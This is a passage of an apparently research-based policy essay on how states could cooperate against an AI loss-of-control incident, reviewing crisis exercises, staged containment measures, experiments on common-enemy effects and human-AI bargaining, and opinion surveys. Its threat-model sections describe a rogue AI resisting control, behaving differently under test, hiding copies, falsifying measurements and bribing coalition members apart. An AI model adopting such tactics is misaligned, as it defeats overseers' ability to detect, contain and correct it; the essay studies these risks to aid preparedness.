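| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 US officials and analysts | Advisers to the US president |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Participants in RAND's series | Advisers to the US president |
| European exercises | 3 | 15–20 senior officials in each | Cabinet members |
| Washington symposium | 1 | Symposium participants | US agencies and foreign actors, including China |
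| AI Futures Project games | 2 that the player described | Not public | The United States, China, Europe, AI companies and AI systems |

A better test would put Chinese and American officials in separate rooms, with different information and a slow connection between them. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, drew on a full-day exercise that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office, so longer exercises with government involvement are possible. Getting officials from both rival governments to take part would be much harder.

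### Who would declare an emergency

The players in Robot Insurgency had three priorities for preparation: faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. Several researchers have started to write such a plan. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also from RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies had no agreed thresholds for triggering an emergency response to a loss of control, and no clear shared view of which warning signs mattered most.

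Most of the information would come from the company that built the AI system. Detection relies on developers' tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with limited checks by outsiders. A system might also behave differently in tests than in use. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. They also want AI companies to practise their emergency procedures regularly.

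These recommendations could make people and states more likely to cooperate. A company with a deadline for reporting incidents would find it harder to delay while it tried to fix the problem quietly. An engineer with legal protection could report the problem if managers did not. Other governments would also have more reason to trust a report made under a rule set before the crisis than an explanation a government gave after a rival accused it of an attack.

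The exercises in Europe support the case for thresholds. Without clear triggers, officials spent time debating what kind of event they were facing instead of responding to it. Agreed thresholds might stop a government from arguing for days about whether it had an emergency, though they would not show who was responsible.

### Which measures would need other states' consent

Gruetzemacher's framework matches the severity of an incident to the measures that could contain it. For an AI system that actively resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends taking increasingly drastic steps, as nuclear strategists once proposed for conflicts between states. Officials would keep each step in place until they had confirmed that it was safe to relax it.

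Gruetzemacher admits that the paper largely leaves out international coordination, a serious gap for incidents that cross borders. The last column of the table is an inference about where that gap would matter.

| Stage | Examples of measures | Where other states would have to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, or isolating one system or data centre | Nowhere, if the AI system is confined to one country |
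| Class 1 | Cutting parts of the network or denying the system computing power | In every country where the measures have to work |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production on a large scale | In every country that has to shut down, and perhaps in neighbours that share its power grid |
| Neutralisation | Removing the threat before restoring services | In every country whose reconnection could let the system spread again |

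The first stage therefore offers the best chance of avoiding the problem of cooperation, because a government that isolated one data centre in time would not need to persuade its rival of anything. It would need to know about the incident early and be willing to act against what might be one of its most valuable companies.

By the second stage, a government might be asking others to accept large losses for a danger they had barely felt. Gruetzemacher suggests that a measure becomes justified when the incident causes roughly as much damage as the measure would. This rule is reasonable for one country, but it can fail when the harm is uneven across countries.

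Suppose that a joint network shutdown would cost each of two countries $200 billion and would stop an AI system from doing $400 billion of damage in the first and $50 billion in the second. The shutdown would prevent $450 billion of damage at a total cost of $400 billion, but the second country would lose $150 billion by taking part. If the first paid it between $150 billion and $200 billion, both would be better off than if they did nothing. They would have to agree on the payment while the system was still running, though, and the officials in the European exercises found negotiations too slow for much simpler kinds of cooperation.

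The automatic circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents could avoid some of this delay. They would include international protocols for disconnecting systems across borders, which the states involved would need to agree on beforehand. Otherwise, a country that suddenly lost its connection might think it was under attack.

The most drastic stage would require extremely strong evidence that the threat was real, and Gruetzemacher concedes that officials may not be able to get it quickly. A government might therefore be asking its rival to shut down power stations, which would probably kill people, on evidence that came partly from the asking government's intelligence services.

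Some global measures could be frightening. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, a 2025 RAND paper by Michael Vermeer considers three: deploying specialised AI tools against the rogue system, shutting down the internet, and setting off nuclear explosions at high altitude to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer considers a complete shutdown of the world's networks particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI system designed to hunt the rogue one would probably need to be just as unconstrained.

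Other governments would have obvious reasons to object to such a hunter entering their networks, especially if a rival had built it, and even stronger reasons to object to a nuclear explosion high above their territory. A state could use either measure without permission, but it would risk the war between governments that it needed to avoid.

Even after containment, the AI system might survive in a restricted form, and Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the measures too early would return everyone to roughly the situation they were in before. Cooperation could therefore be hardest in this last stage. Each country would lose money and perhaps lives with every extra week without normal networks, so each would be tempted to reconnect first. If one did, its neighbours would have to decide whether to trust its claim that its networks were clean.

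Domestic preparations would make these choices less painful. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if their countries had reserves of food and medicine and backup sources of power. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted backups for similar reasons. Governments could make these preparations without trusting each other, and citizens would have less reason to fear a shutdown more than the AI system. The preparations would also make a country better able to keep its side of an agreement. But Gruetzemacher expects that many measures to stop a loss of control from becoming permanent, such as stronger safeguards on robots and power stations, would have a limited effect unless countries around the world adopted them.

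## Experiments on cooperation against a shared threat and towards AI

Officials in a crisis exercise all hear the same story, so nobody can tell how they would have treated China if the story had included no rogue AI agents. Experiments can answer such questions because researchers randomly assign some volunteers to think about robots and others about something else, or expose volunteers to different levels of danger, and then compare what they do.

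### Whether thinking about robots widens "us"

People favour members of their own group even when the group means almost nothing. In classic experiments, researchers divided strangers by coin toss, and the strangers gave more money to members of their own group. But everyone belongs to several groups, such as a family, a country and the human species. According to the theory of *common ingroup identity*, people become less prejudiced against outsiders when they think of a larger group that includes them both. Seeing AI as an outside group might therefore lead people to treat humanity as their own group.

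Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested this idea in six studies with 3,312 participants. In the first, Americans who were more anxious about robots tended to be less prejudiced against immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations. The correlations were weak, between −0.16 and −0.25. For part of the analysis, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer from each of their answers. This can make correlations more negative, because anyone who rates one thing above their own average has to rate something else below it.

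In the second study, 323 people read either an article saying that robots were taking more and more jobs or one saying that this was largely a myth. Those who read the first article reported less anxiety about other groups and named fewer groups they would not want as neighbours (an average of 0.38 out of four, against 0.59). Both differences were about 0.22 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random reader of the first article would be less prejudiced than a random reader of the second about 56 per cent of the time.

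The p-values for these differences were 0.044 and 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and a third measure was above it at 0.09. The study also had no neutral control group, so the differences may have arisen because the article about robots as a passing fad made its readers more prejudiced, even if the other article had no effect.

The later studies used different methods:

- **Ratings.** In the third study, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of various groups as doctors, politicians or partners for their children. Those who also had to rate a humanoid robot scored the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale.
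- **Pay.** In the fourth, 729 people divided imaginary bonuses among workers in a future community. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than White ones on average. When some were robots, the gap was $1.29.
- **Essays.** In the fifth, 583 people wrote about robot workers, an anxious moment or their breakfast. Those who wrote about robots then identified with about one more human group, but they were no less prejudiced overall on any of the three measures.
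- **A prompt about the future.** In the sixth, 607 people read a prompt about robots marrying people and running for office, or a neutral one. Those who read about robots felt closer to humanity and rated other groups about 5 points higher.

Together, the studies suggest a small effect, which Jackson and colleagues estimate at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The ratings may exaggerate it, because someone asked to imagine a robot marrying their daughter may rate an immigrant higher by comparison without feeling any differently about immigrants. Such comparisons are less likely to explain the results for bonuses, but the bonuses were imaginary.

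No direct replication seems to have been published. The nearest follow-up, *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, found across four studies that people who used AI more often identified more strongly with humanity. One of the studies adjusted for education, age, foreign travel and how threatening people found AI. But the studies don't show that using AI caused the stronger identification, and using a chatbot is very different from being attacked by an AI system.

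People can also feel closer to humanity without doing more for it. In *Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?*, volunteers scored higher on some questions about identifying with humanity after they looked at a picture of the Earth and wrote about what it means to be human. Researchers now treat feeling close to other people and wanting to help them as separate parts of that identity, because they relate to behaviour differently.

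Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, had an AI chatbot talk to 658 White Americans about Latin American immigrants. When the chatbot stressed a shared American identity, participants became less likely to see immigrants as a separate group and said they were more willing to help them. Stressing that identity had no statistically significant direct effect on participants' behavior. If a short conversation changes how people see other groups more easily than how they act, a speech about humanity's common enemy might do the same.

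### When people blame immigrants for automation

Fear of automation can also turn people against one another. In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz reported 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven of the studies used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. People who saw automation as more harmful to workers tended to have more negative attitudes toward immigrants, even after adjusting for political ideology and worries about other threats to jobs, such as companies moving work overseas.

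The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes the researchers' final experiment, in which participants chose which workers a company should lay off. Some learned that the company was restructuring and others that it was replacing people with new technology. The second group chose to lay off a larger percentage of the immigrants.

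Jackson and colleagues found something similar in their own data from 37 countries. Over 42 years, prejudice grew most in the countries that automated fastest, and rising unemployment explained part of the pattern. They suggest the effect depends on how people picture the machines. A humanoid robot in a factory may look like a member of a different group, which makes other humans seem more alike, whereas a self-checkout till means fewer jobs to compete for. People who lose their jobs to automation may also not know the cause and blame foreigners instead.

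This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither team tested it directly. If it is right, an AI system that openly attacked people would be more likely to unite them than one whose effects they noticed only as unemployment, shortages or higher prices. The slow capture described earlier would be much more like the self-checkout till than an open attack. A government could wrongly blame a rival for shortages the AI had caused, just as a worker might wrongly blame immigrants for the loss of his job.

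### Siding with a machine on one's own team

Common ingroup identity predicts unity only if people see humans as one group and machines as another. In several earlier experiments described in *Our Robots, Our Team*, participants grouped themselves by team instead. They gave "painful" noise blasts to humans on the opposing team to spare robots on their own. The robots had little more than a head and eyes, and participants did not think of them as especially human. Participants still preferred their human teammates to their robot teammates, but they treated human and robot opponents alike.

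*Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* reports four experiments that put people into arbitrary teams for a reaction-time competition. Participants felt more empathy for their teammates and took more pleasure in their opponents' misfortunes. Neither bias changed when the player was a robot instead of a human, or when the robots looked more human. Both biases were stronger in people who identified more with their team.

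These games make it easier to imagine a country treating its own AI systems as part of its own group and a rival state's engineers as outsiders. If American and Chinese officials had to decide which systems to shut down, each side might trust its own systems for longer than the evidence justified. However, the robots in the games were harmless, so the results do not show that soldiers would defend an AI system that had killed people.

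An attack might weaken that loyalty. In two experiments, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) tested whether bad behaviour by one AI or human assistant at work changed people's attitudes to others of the same kind. It did for AI assistants in both experiments, but for human assistants the effect disappeared once the assistant had a name and the question was about humans in general. People who judged all AI systems by the conduct of one would be harder for a hostile system to win over, but they might also refuse to use a safe system that could help contain it.

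PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes five experiments by researchers who suspected that as AI comes to seem more human, people may come to seem less so. One experiment tested for a link between seeing social and emotional abilities in a robot and being willing to mistreat human employees. Jackson and colleagues proposed roughly the reverse of this idea that robots' likeness to people would do harm, because in their theory the contrast between robots and people does good.

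### Bargaining with players labelled AI

An AI system that tried to make a separate deal would need people to accept it as a partner. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested how the label "AI" affects this. The researchers put 2,234 Americans into groups of three to bargain over 12 points worth real money. All three players could agree on a division, or any two could agree and leave the third with nothing. A deal became final once the players had held to it for ten seconds, and the points steadily lost value, becoming worthless after two minutes. Each group played ten rounds.

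The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human. Players did not know which label the others saw for them. Any difference in how people treated the two kinds of opponent therefore had to come from the label, not from how an AI system plays.

In groups with both labels, players whom the others saw as AI earned about 18 per cent less per round (£0.725 against £0.879). They were part of 83.5 per cent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 per cent for those labelled human. Exclusion from agreements accounted for about 29 per cent of the gap in earnings, and worse terms in the agreements they joined accounted for the rest. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, their opening proposals gave the human-labelled opponent an average of 3.33 points and the AI-labelled opponent 2.39.

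When players labelled human had one opponent of each kind, they made 62.9 per cent of their two-player deals with the human-labelled one. For players labelled AI, the figure was 52.8 per cent. This difference is weak evidence of human solidarity, because the players labelled AI were also people and did not know about their label, so they had no reason to feel less loyal to humans.

The likely explanation is that a preference produces a deal only when it is mutual. In a group with two human-labelled players and one AI-labelled player, each human-labelled player sees the other as the only human opponent, so both prefer the same deal. In a group with two AI-labelled players and one human-labelled player, both AI-labelled players prefer the human-labelled player, who sees two AI opponents and has no reason to prefer either. Even a modest preference for human partners could therefore keep an alliance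 together if each partner could see that the other was human and shared the preference.

The preference did not seem to depend on humans offering better deals. Players kept an average of 5.37 points in two-player deals with an AI-labelled partner and 5.26 with a human-labelled one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in earnings barely changed over ten rounds, and it was about as large when players were told that the AI acted on behalf of a human as when they were told that it acted for itself. So an AI system might not gain much by claiming to represent a friendly government.

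The experiment does not show how many extra points an AI would have had to offer to persuade people to abandon a human partner. Human and AI players were dividing the same 12 points, whereas the AI system in the bargaining model could offer a state more than the state would get from its alliance with its rival. People's opening proposals gave AI opponents about one point less than human opponents, so a fairly small bonus might have been enough. But they may have offered less because they expected an AI to accept it, in which case the gap does not measure loyalty.

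The AI-labelled players were not dangerous either. Participants had no reason to think that a deal with one would hurt people outside the game, and they could earn at most £3.06 from a round. People might reject a far better offer from a system that had attacked hospitals, or accept a worse one because they feared the system.

A record of good behavior could also overcome people's reluctance to cooperate with a known AI. Godazgar and colleagues cite *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang et al., 2025), in which people were at first less likely to choose partners they knew to be AI. The AI partners behaved more generously than the human ones, and once participants learned this, they increasingly chose the AI. An AI system might gain human partners in the same way by keeping its early bargains, even if it planned to break later ones.

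Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found that labelling a computer program as a human or an AI made no detectable difference to cooperation. They had 236 people play a game in groups of four, each made up of three humans and a simple program. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally among the four. Each token contributed created 1.5 tokens for the group but returned only 0.375 to the player who gave it, so players had an incentive to free-ride on others' contributions.

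Average contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. People gave more when the others had given more in the previous round, regardless of the program's label. Mutzner and colleagues ruled out an average effect of the label larger than 5 tokens.

The difference between the two results probably comes from what the players could see. In the bargaining game, they could choose a partner and make an opponent a worse offer. In the common-fund game, they saw only the total, so they could not tell what the AI had contributed or give it less than the others. The human players contributed similar amounts whether the program put in everything or nothing, so it isn't surprising that they did not react to how it was labelled.

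An alliance against an AI system could resemble either game. If governments could see only whether the system was still spreading, a member that had made a private deal with it might go unnoticed for some time. Inspections would let the others identify and exclude that member, but they would also show which governments had done less, and others might use this as an excuse to do less themselves.

### Common enemies and shared risks

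The *common-enemy effect* is the tendency of rivals to cooperate more when they face a shared threat. In a 1954 study, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided boys at an American summer camp into two groups and let them compete until they were hostile. He then gave them problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failure of the camp's water supply, and the hostility declined. In an earlier study, he had brought rival groups together by having them play as one team against boys from another camp. This also worked, but he noted that it created a larger conflict.

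A human enemy can also make members of a group cooperate more, even if they had no quarrel with each other to begin with. In *Cooperation in Intergroup and Single-Group Social Dilemmas* (1994), Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef compared a game between two teams with a game for one team. Players had the same incentive in both games to let their teammates do the work, but they were more willing to make a sacrifice for their team when it had a rival. Shared danger is not enough to produce this effect if people do not see themselves as one team, and governments may not see themselves that way.

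In other experiments the threat is a disaster rather than an enemy. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues imitated climate change with a game for groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, an average of €20 each, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability the students knew in advance.

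The table gives the results for the three probabilities, with ten groups for each.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected money left per player if nobody pays | Money left per player if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that faced a 10 per cent risk acted reasonably, since they could expect to keep more by gambling. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying. The students in those groups knew the exact risk, and each would have been far better off if all had paid their share. But the rules did not fix each student's share, so a student who paid only €10 could hope that the other five would pay €22 each. If several students hoped for this, the group would miss its target. The game is therefore partly an assurance problem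 and partly a free-rider problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from self-preservation most closely matches the 90 per cent condition, in which half of the groups still failed. Governments can use treaties and negotiate for months, which these students could not, but they also face domestic opponents and may disagree about the risk. If one government put the chance of disaster at 90 per cent and another at 10 per cent, the second might refuse to contribute, which would be sensible if its estimate were right.

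### Not knowing where the disaster begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether groups would cooperate with less certainty than the students, who knew that €120 would make them safe. Groups could avoid a disaster by contributing enough in total, and players could announce proposals and pledges before they paid. Most groups avoided the disaster when players knew how much was enough. Uncertainty about how much damage the disaster would do made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much their group had to contribute.

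A simplified example shows why. Suppose ten countries need to contribute 150 units of effort in total. Each country loses 1 point for every unit it contributes, and every country loses 20 points if the total falls short. If the total would otherwise be 149, any country should contribute the last unit, because it gives up 1 point to avoid losing 20. If a country expects each of the others to contribute 15 units, it should contribute 15 too, because it gives up 15 points to avoid losing 20.

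If the required total could instead be anything from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 0.2 (1 per cent of 20) to the country that supplies the unit, which is less than the cost of 1, so the country would rather not supply it. But the unit is worth 2 to the ten countries together, so the uncertainty turns an assurance problem into a free-rider problem, in which all the countries lose when each makes the choice that is best for itself.

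The width of the range is what matters. If the required total lies within a range of w units, one more unit is worth 20/w to the country that supplies it, which is more than its cost only if

20/w > 1, so w < 20

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range and found a dividing line of this kind. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow but almost always failed when it was wide. Slightly better information might therefore achieve nothing if it left the range too wide, but a further small improvement could turn failure into success.

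In a loss of control, governments would face the corresponding question of how much containment is enough. They might not know whether they had to clean 90 per cent of infected networks or 99.9 per cent, or whether a shutdown should last a week or three months. A government that could not tell whether its own sacrifice would make a difference would be tempted to stop early.

The finding about damage is more encouraging, because it suggests that governments need not agree on exactly how bad an AI disaster would be. But the players in that experiment knew that the disaster would be costly in any case. Some real officials might expect extinction while others expect no serious harm.

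### A danger that can make offers

The danger in these games follows fixed rules, whereas an AI system could try to stop people from cooperating against it, for example by making itself look less dangerous. In Milinski and colleagues' experiment, lowering the risk from 90 to 10 per cent reduced the number of successful groups from five to none. An AI system could have a similar effect by persuading governments that it was harmless, even if the real risk stayed the same.

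An AI system could also keep people uncertain about how much effort they needed to make. It could hide some of its copies, or let people delete many of them so that they believed they had finished. A climate threshold may also be hard to find, but scientists can narrow the range with better measurements, whereas an AI system would have a motive to falsify their measurements.

Finally, it could pay someone to leave. Suppose that all six students in the 90 per cent version of Milinski and colleagues' game plan to pay €20 each. If the plan works, each student will keep €20. If one student pays nothing and the others do not make up the difference, the group will fail, and that student can expect to keep only €4. An outside party could make dropping out profitable by guaranteeing the student more than €16, whatever happened to the rest of the group. The other five could still reach the target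 by paying €24 each, but only if they noticed the gap in time and did not fear that another student had taken the same offer.

None of these experiments includes such a player. Researchers could easily add one to Milinski and colleagues' game, giving it its own money, a private channel to each student, and a reward if the group fails. They could tell half of the groups that the player was an AI and the other half that it was a human. Comparing the groups would show whether people were more reluctant to take a bribe from an AI, and varying the size of the bribe would show how much extra money it took to overcome that reluctance.

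## Surveys of what people say they would support

Surveys can ask people about real rivals, such as the United States and China, which most of these games could not.

### An appeal to common humanity

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether different arguments would change what Americans wanted to do about an AI race with China. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them between 6 and 14 June 2018. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the research. Everyone read that the two countries were beginning an "AI arms race". About a quarter read nothing more, and the others also read one of three texts:

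- **Nationalist.** Some military and technology leaders want the United States to invest much more in AI, and a leaked official memo warns that China has the basic components it needs to win.
- **War risk.** The race could lead both countries to use military AI that they cannot control, and Elon Musk warns of a third world war.
- **Common humanity.** The warning about the race is the same, but the quotation comes from Stephen Hawking, who says that AI could be a disaster for civilisation or, with proper management, good for the world.

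Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

| Text | People | Agreed with investing more | Agreed with cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
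| None | 510 | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| War risk | 493 | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 51.2% |

The common-humanity text raised support for cooperation by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. According to *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, only the war-risk text had a detectable effect. It lowered average agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but this was a small shift on the scale of −2 to 2, from about 0.61 to 0.45.

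Even this effect may not be real. Testing three texts on two statements gives six comparisons. If none of the texts had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 26 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. The common-humanity text contained the same warning about war and did not lower support for military investment, although Hawking's more hopeful words may have offset the warning.

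The experiment is only a loose test of Reagan's intuition about an alien threat, because the danger in the text was a race between two human governments. It did show that many people see no conflict between cooperating and arming. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for cooperating barely predicted support for more military AI. On average, respondents put the chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI safe at 48 per cent, and this kind of doubt is the obstacle to cooperation in an assurance problem.

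### Limits with other countries, and limits without China

The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10–11 June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 55 per cent supported and 26 per cent opposed "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI". Republicans were less supportive (49 per cent to 33 per cent) than Democrats (55 per cent to 28 per cent).

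The question was about coordinating with allies, and China appeared in it only as an adversary that might carry on without restrictions, so this is not quite support for a deal with China. In the same poll, 64 per cent supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16 per cent opposed them. Some respondents may therefore have pictured an agreement among allies against a rival.

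A deal with China could also divide people who agree about AI. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, asked 1,000 Americans in May whether 25 years of free trade and close economic ties with China had been good for the United States. About 78 per cent of Democrats said it had been very good or more good than bad, compared with 42 per cent of Republicans. This partisan gap is far wider than the one over shared standards.

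Surveys give mixed evidence on whether Americans would accept limits on AI if China did not. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April most American voters, when they had to choose, preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the country's lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that people wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

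Someone could hold both of these views if they thought that China would slow down too, or that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. Few Americans seem to think their country is that far ahead. In the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey from 22–28 June, respondents who named a leader were about three times as likely to name China as the United States. But *People around the world see a winner on AI* describes a poll by the British firm Public First in which just over half of Americans considered their own country the dominant AI superpower. The pollsters asked at different times and in different words, and many of Pew's respondents were not sure. People with such unsettled views about who is ahead might easily change their minds about slowing down too.

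It is also unclear how much Americans care about winning the AI race. In the Pew survey, 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September, slightly less than half called competing with China highly important, while about 80 per cent said the same of keeping AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But respondents could rate both goals as important, so they did not have to choose between them.

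### Whom people trust with a dangerous system

Americans mostly want the government to supervise AI companies. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 62 per cent preferred government-led safety standards and 24 per cent preferred company-led ones. The institute had an interest in this result, but CBS News also found that people doubted companies would manage AI responsibly on their own.

They have much less confidence in the politicians who would do the supervising. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) adds that 23 per cent thought the Democrats would handle AI better, 21 per cent chose the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that about half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in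 the US military to develop AI for the public good, and that both ranked above the federal government.

People may want a strong government response and still distrust whoever leads it. Survey questions about safety standards do not measure how many people would expect leaders to give up emergency powers afterwards.

Many people also doubt that their preferences will prevail. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey in October in which nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, but half expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

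The polls bear less directly on whether people would accept rule by an AI system. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports that three-quarters of Americans think AI cannot make ethical decisions. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,500 adults with YouGov on 16–19 March and found that people who would not let AI handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use in military analysis. Both results suggest that few people would welcome an AI government, but respondents were not comparing AI with an alternative they disliked. Someone who doubts a machine's ethics could still think it would do less harm than the politicians in power. None of the questions was about giving AI systems legal rights, which people might support without wanting to be ruled by them.

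### Differences by party, income and country

Democrats and Republicans give similar answers to general questions about control. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans wanted the most powerful systems to have an off switch. They differ more about the pace and dangers of AI. AP-NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. Majorities in both parties thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the same poll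 of more than 2,500 people.

This agreement might not last. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found smaller party differences over AI regulation than over other issues, and suggested the issue was too new for the parties to have fixed positions. In a crisis, the parties would have to take positions quickly. If a president ordered a shutdown, people might judge it by what they thought of the president, as many did with public health measures during the pandemic.

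In a 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe found that 59 per cent of people with household incomes above $100,000 a year supported developing AI, compared with 33 per cent of those with household incomes below $30,000. In both groups, fewer people supported building machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person (47 and 24 per cent). Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic, which would fit Drago and Laine's worry that some people will benefit while others are harmed.

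In the October 2026 poll, by contrast, majorities in every income group saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. The gap may remain, because people can expect AI to destroy jobs and still want it for the profits. A household earning $100,000 is also in a very different position from the owner of an AI company. A random sample of 2,000 adults would usually include nobody from the richest 0.01 per cent, so these polls give almost no evidence about the people who could delay a shutdown.

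Such results can differ between surveys, even on which age group is more worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that concern about AI's risks outweighed excitement for 41 per cent of voters under 35 and 73 per cent of those aged 65 or over. AP-NORC found more worry among the young, with about 70 per cent of adults under 30 thinking AI was moving too fast, against 60 per cent of those aged 60 or over. The surveys used different questions and samples, either of which could explain the reversal.

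Evidence from other countries is even harder to compare. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities about AI in April 2024, and 80 per cent agreed that it would do more good than harm. In the October 2026 poll, 42 per cent of Americans called AI good for society. Chinese people may be more optimistic than Americans, but students at two elite universities are not typical of China, and the surveys were more than two years apart. Some students may also have hesitated to criticise a technology their government promotes. Even an accurate measure of Chinese opinion would not show how the Chinese government would respond to a loss of control, since its leaders do not have to win elections.

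For Europe, Zhang and Dafoe used a 2017 survey by Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme. Eighty-eight per cent of people in the EU agreed that robots and AI require careful management, as did 82 per cent of Americans a year later. Agreement ranged from 75 per cent in Romania to 96 per cent in the Netherlands. But almost any policy could count as careful management, so Romanians and the Dutch might want very different things from their governments in a crisis.

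### Whether opinion changed after July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might have been the kind of warning event that changes minds, but no pollster seems to have published answers to the same question from before and after it. The nearest comparison is between two different polls. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in a survey of 17–23 February. The AP-NORC poll found 64 per cent in September.

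These similar figures do not show whether concern rose, fell or stayed the same, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for almost everyone. Among people who gave Pew an opinion, 75 per cent thought AI was moving too fast.

It was also already high. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described worsening views of AI in March, so even a clear rise by September might have continued an existing trend.

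### Why stated support is weak evidence

None of these surveys asked what people would do during a loss of control, and no other published survey seems to have. A useful survey could describe an AI system spreading through several countries and ask whether respondents would accept two weeks without the internet to stop it. Pollsters could tell some respondents that China had agreed to do the same, others that China had refused, and others that the AI system had promised to leave their country alone.

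Small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. The AI Policy Institute asked about temporarily banning the development of AI systems more powerful than those that exist. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban, but only 21 per cent did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures, although the ban was described almost identically. Public support for a shutdown could likewise vary widely depending on what other options people thought the government had. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that raising the prospect of Chinese leadership in AI could soften support for restrictions at home.

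Some questions also combine two claims. In the same AI Policy Institute poll, 84 per cent agreed with a statement that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Someone who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to look into it might well have agreed.

Many respondents may have thought little about these issues before a pollster asked. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, more than a third of the people who read no extra text either had no opinion on cooperating with China or neither agreed nor disagreed. Opinions may be firmer now that AI has become an issue in American elections, but few voters have had to consider what they would do if their own government and an AI system made competing demands.

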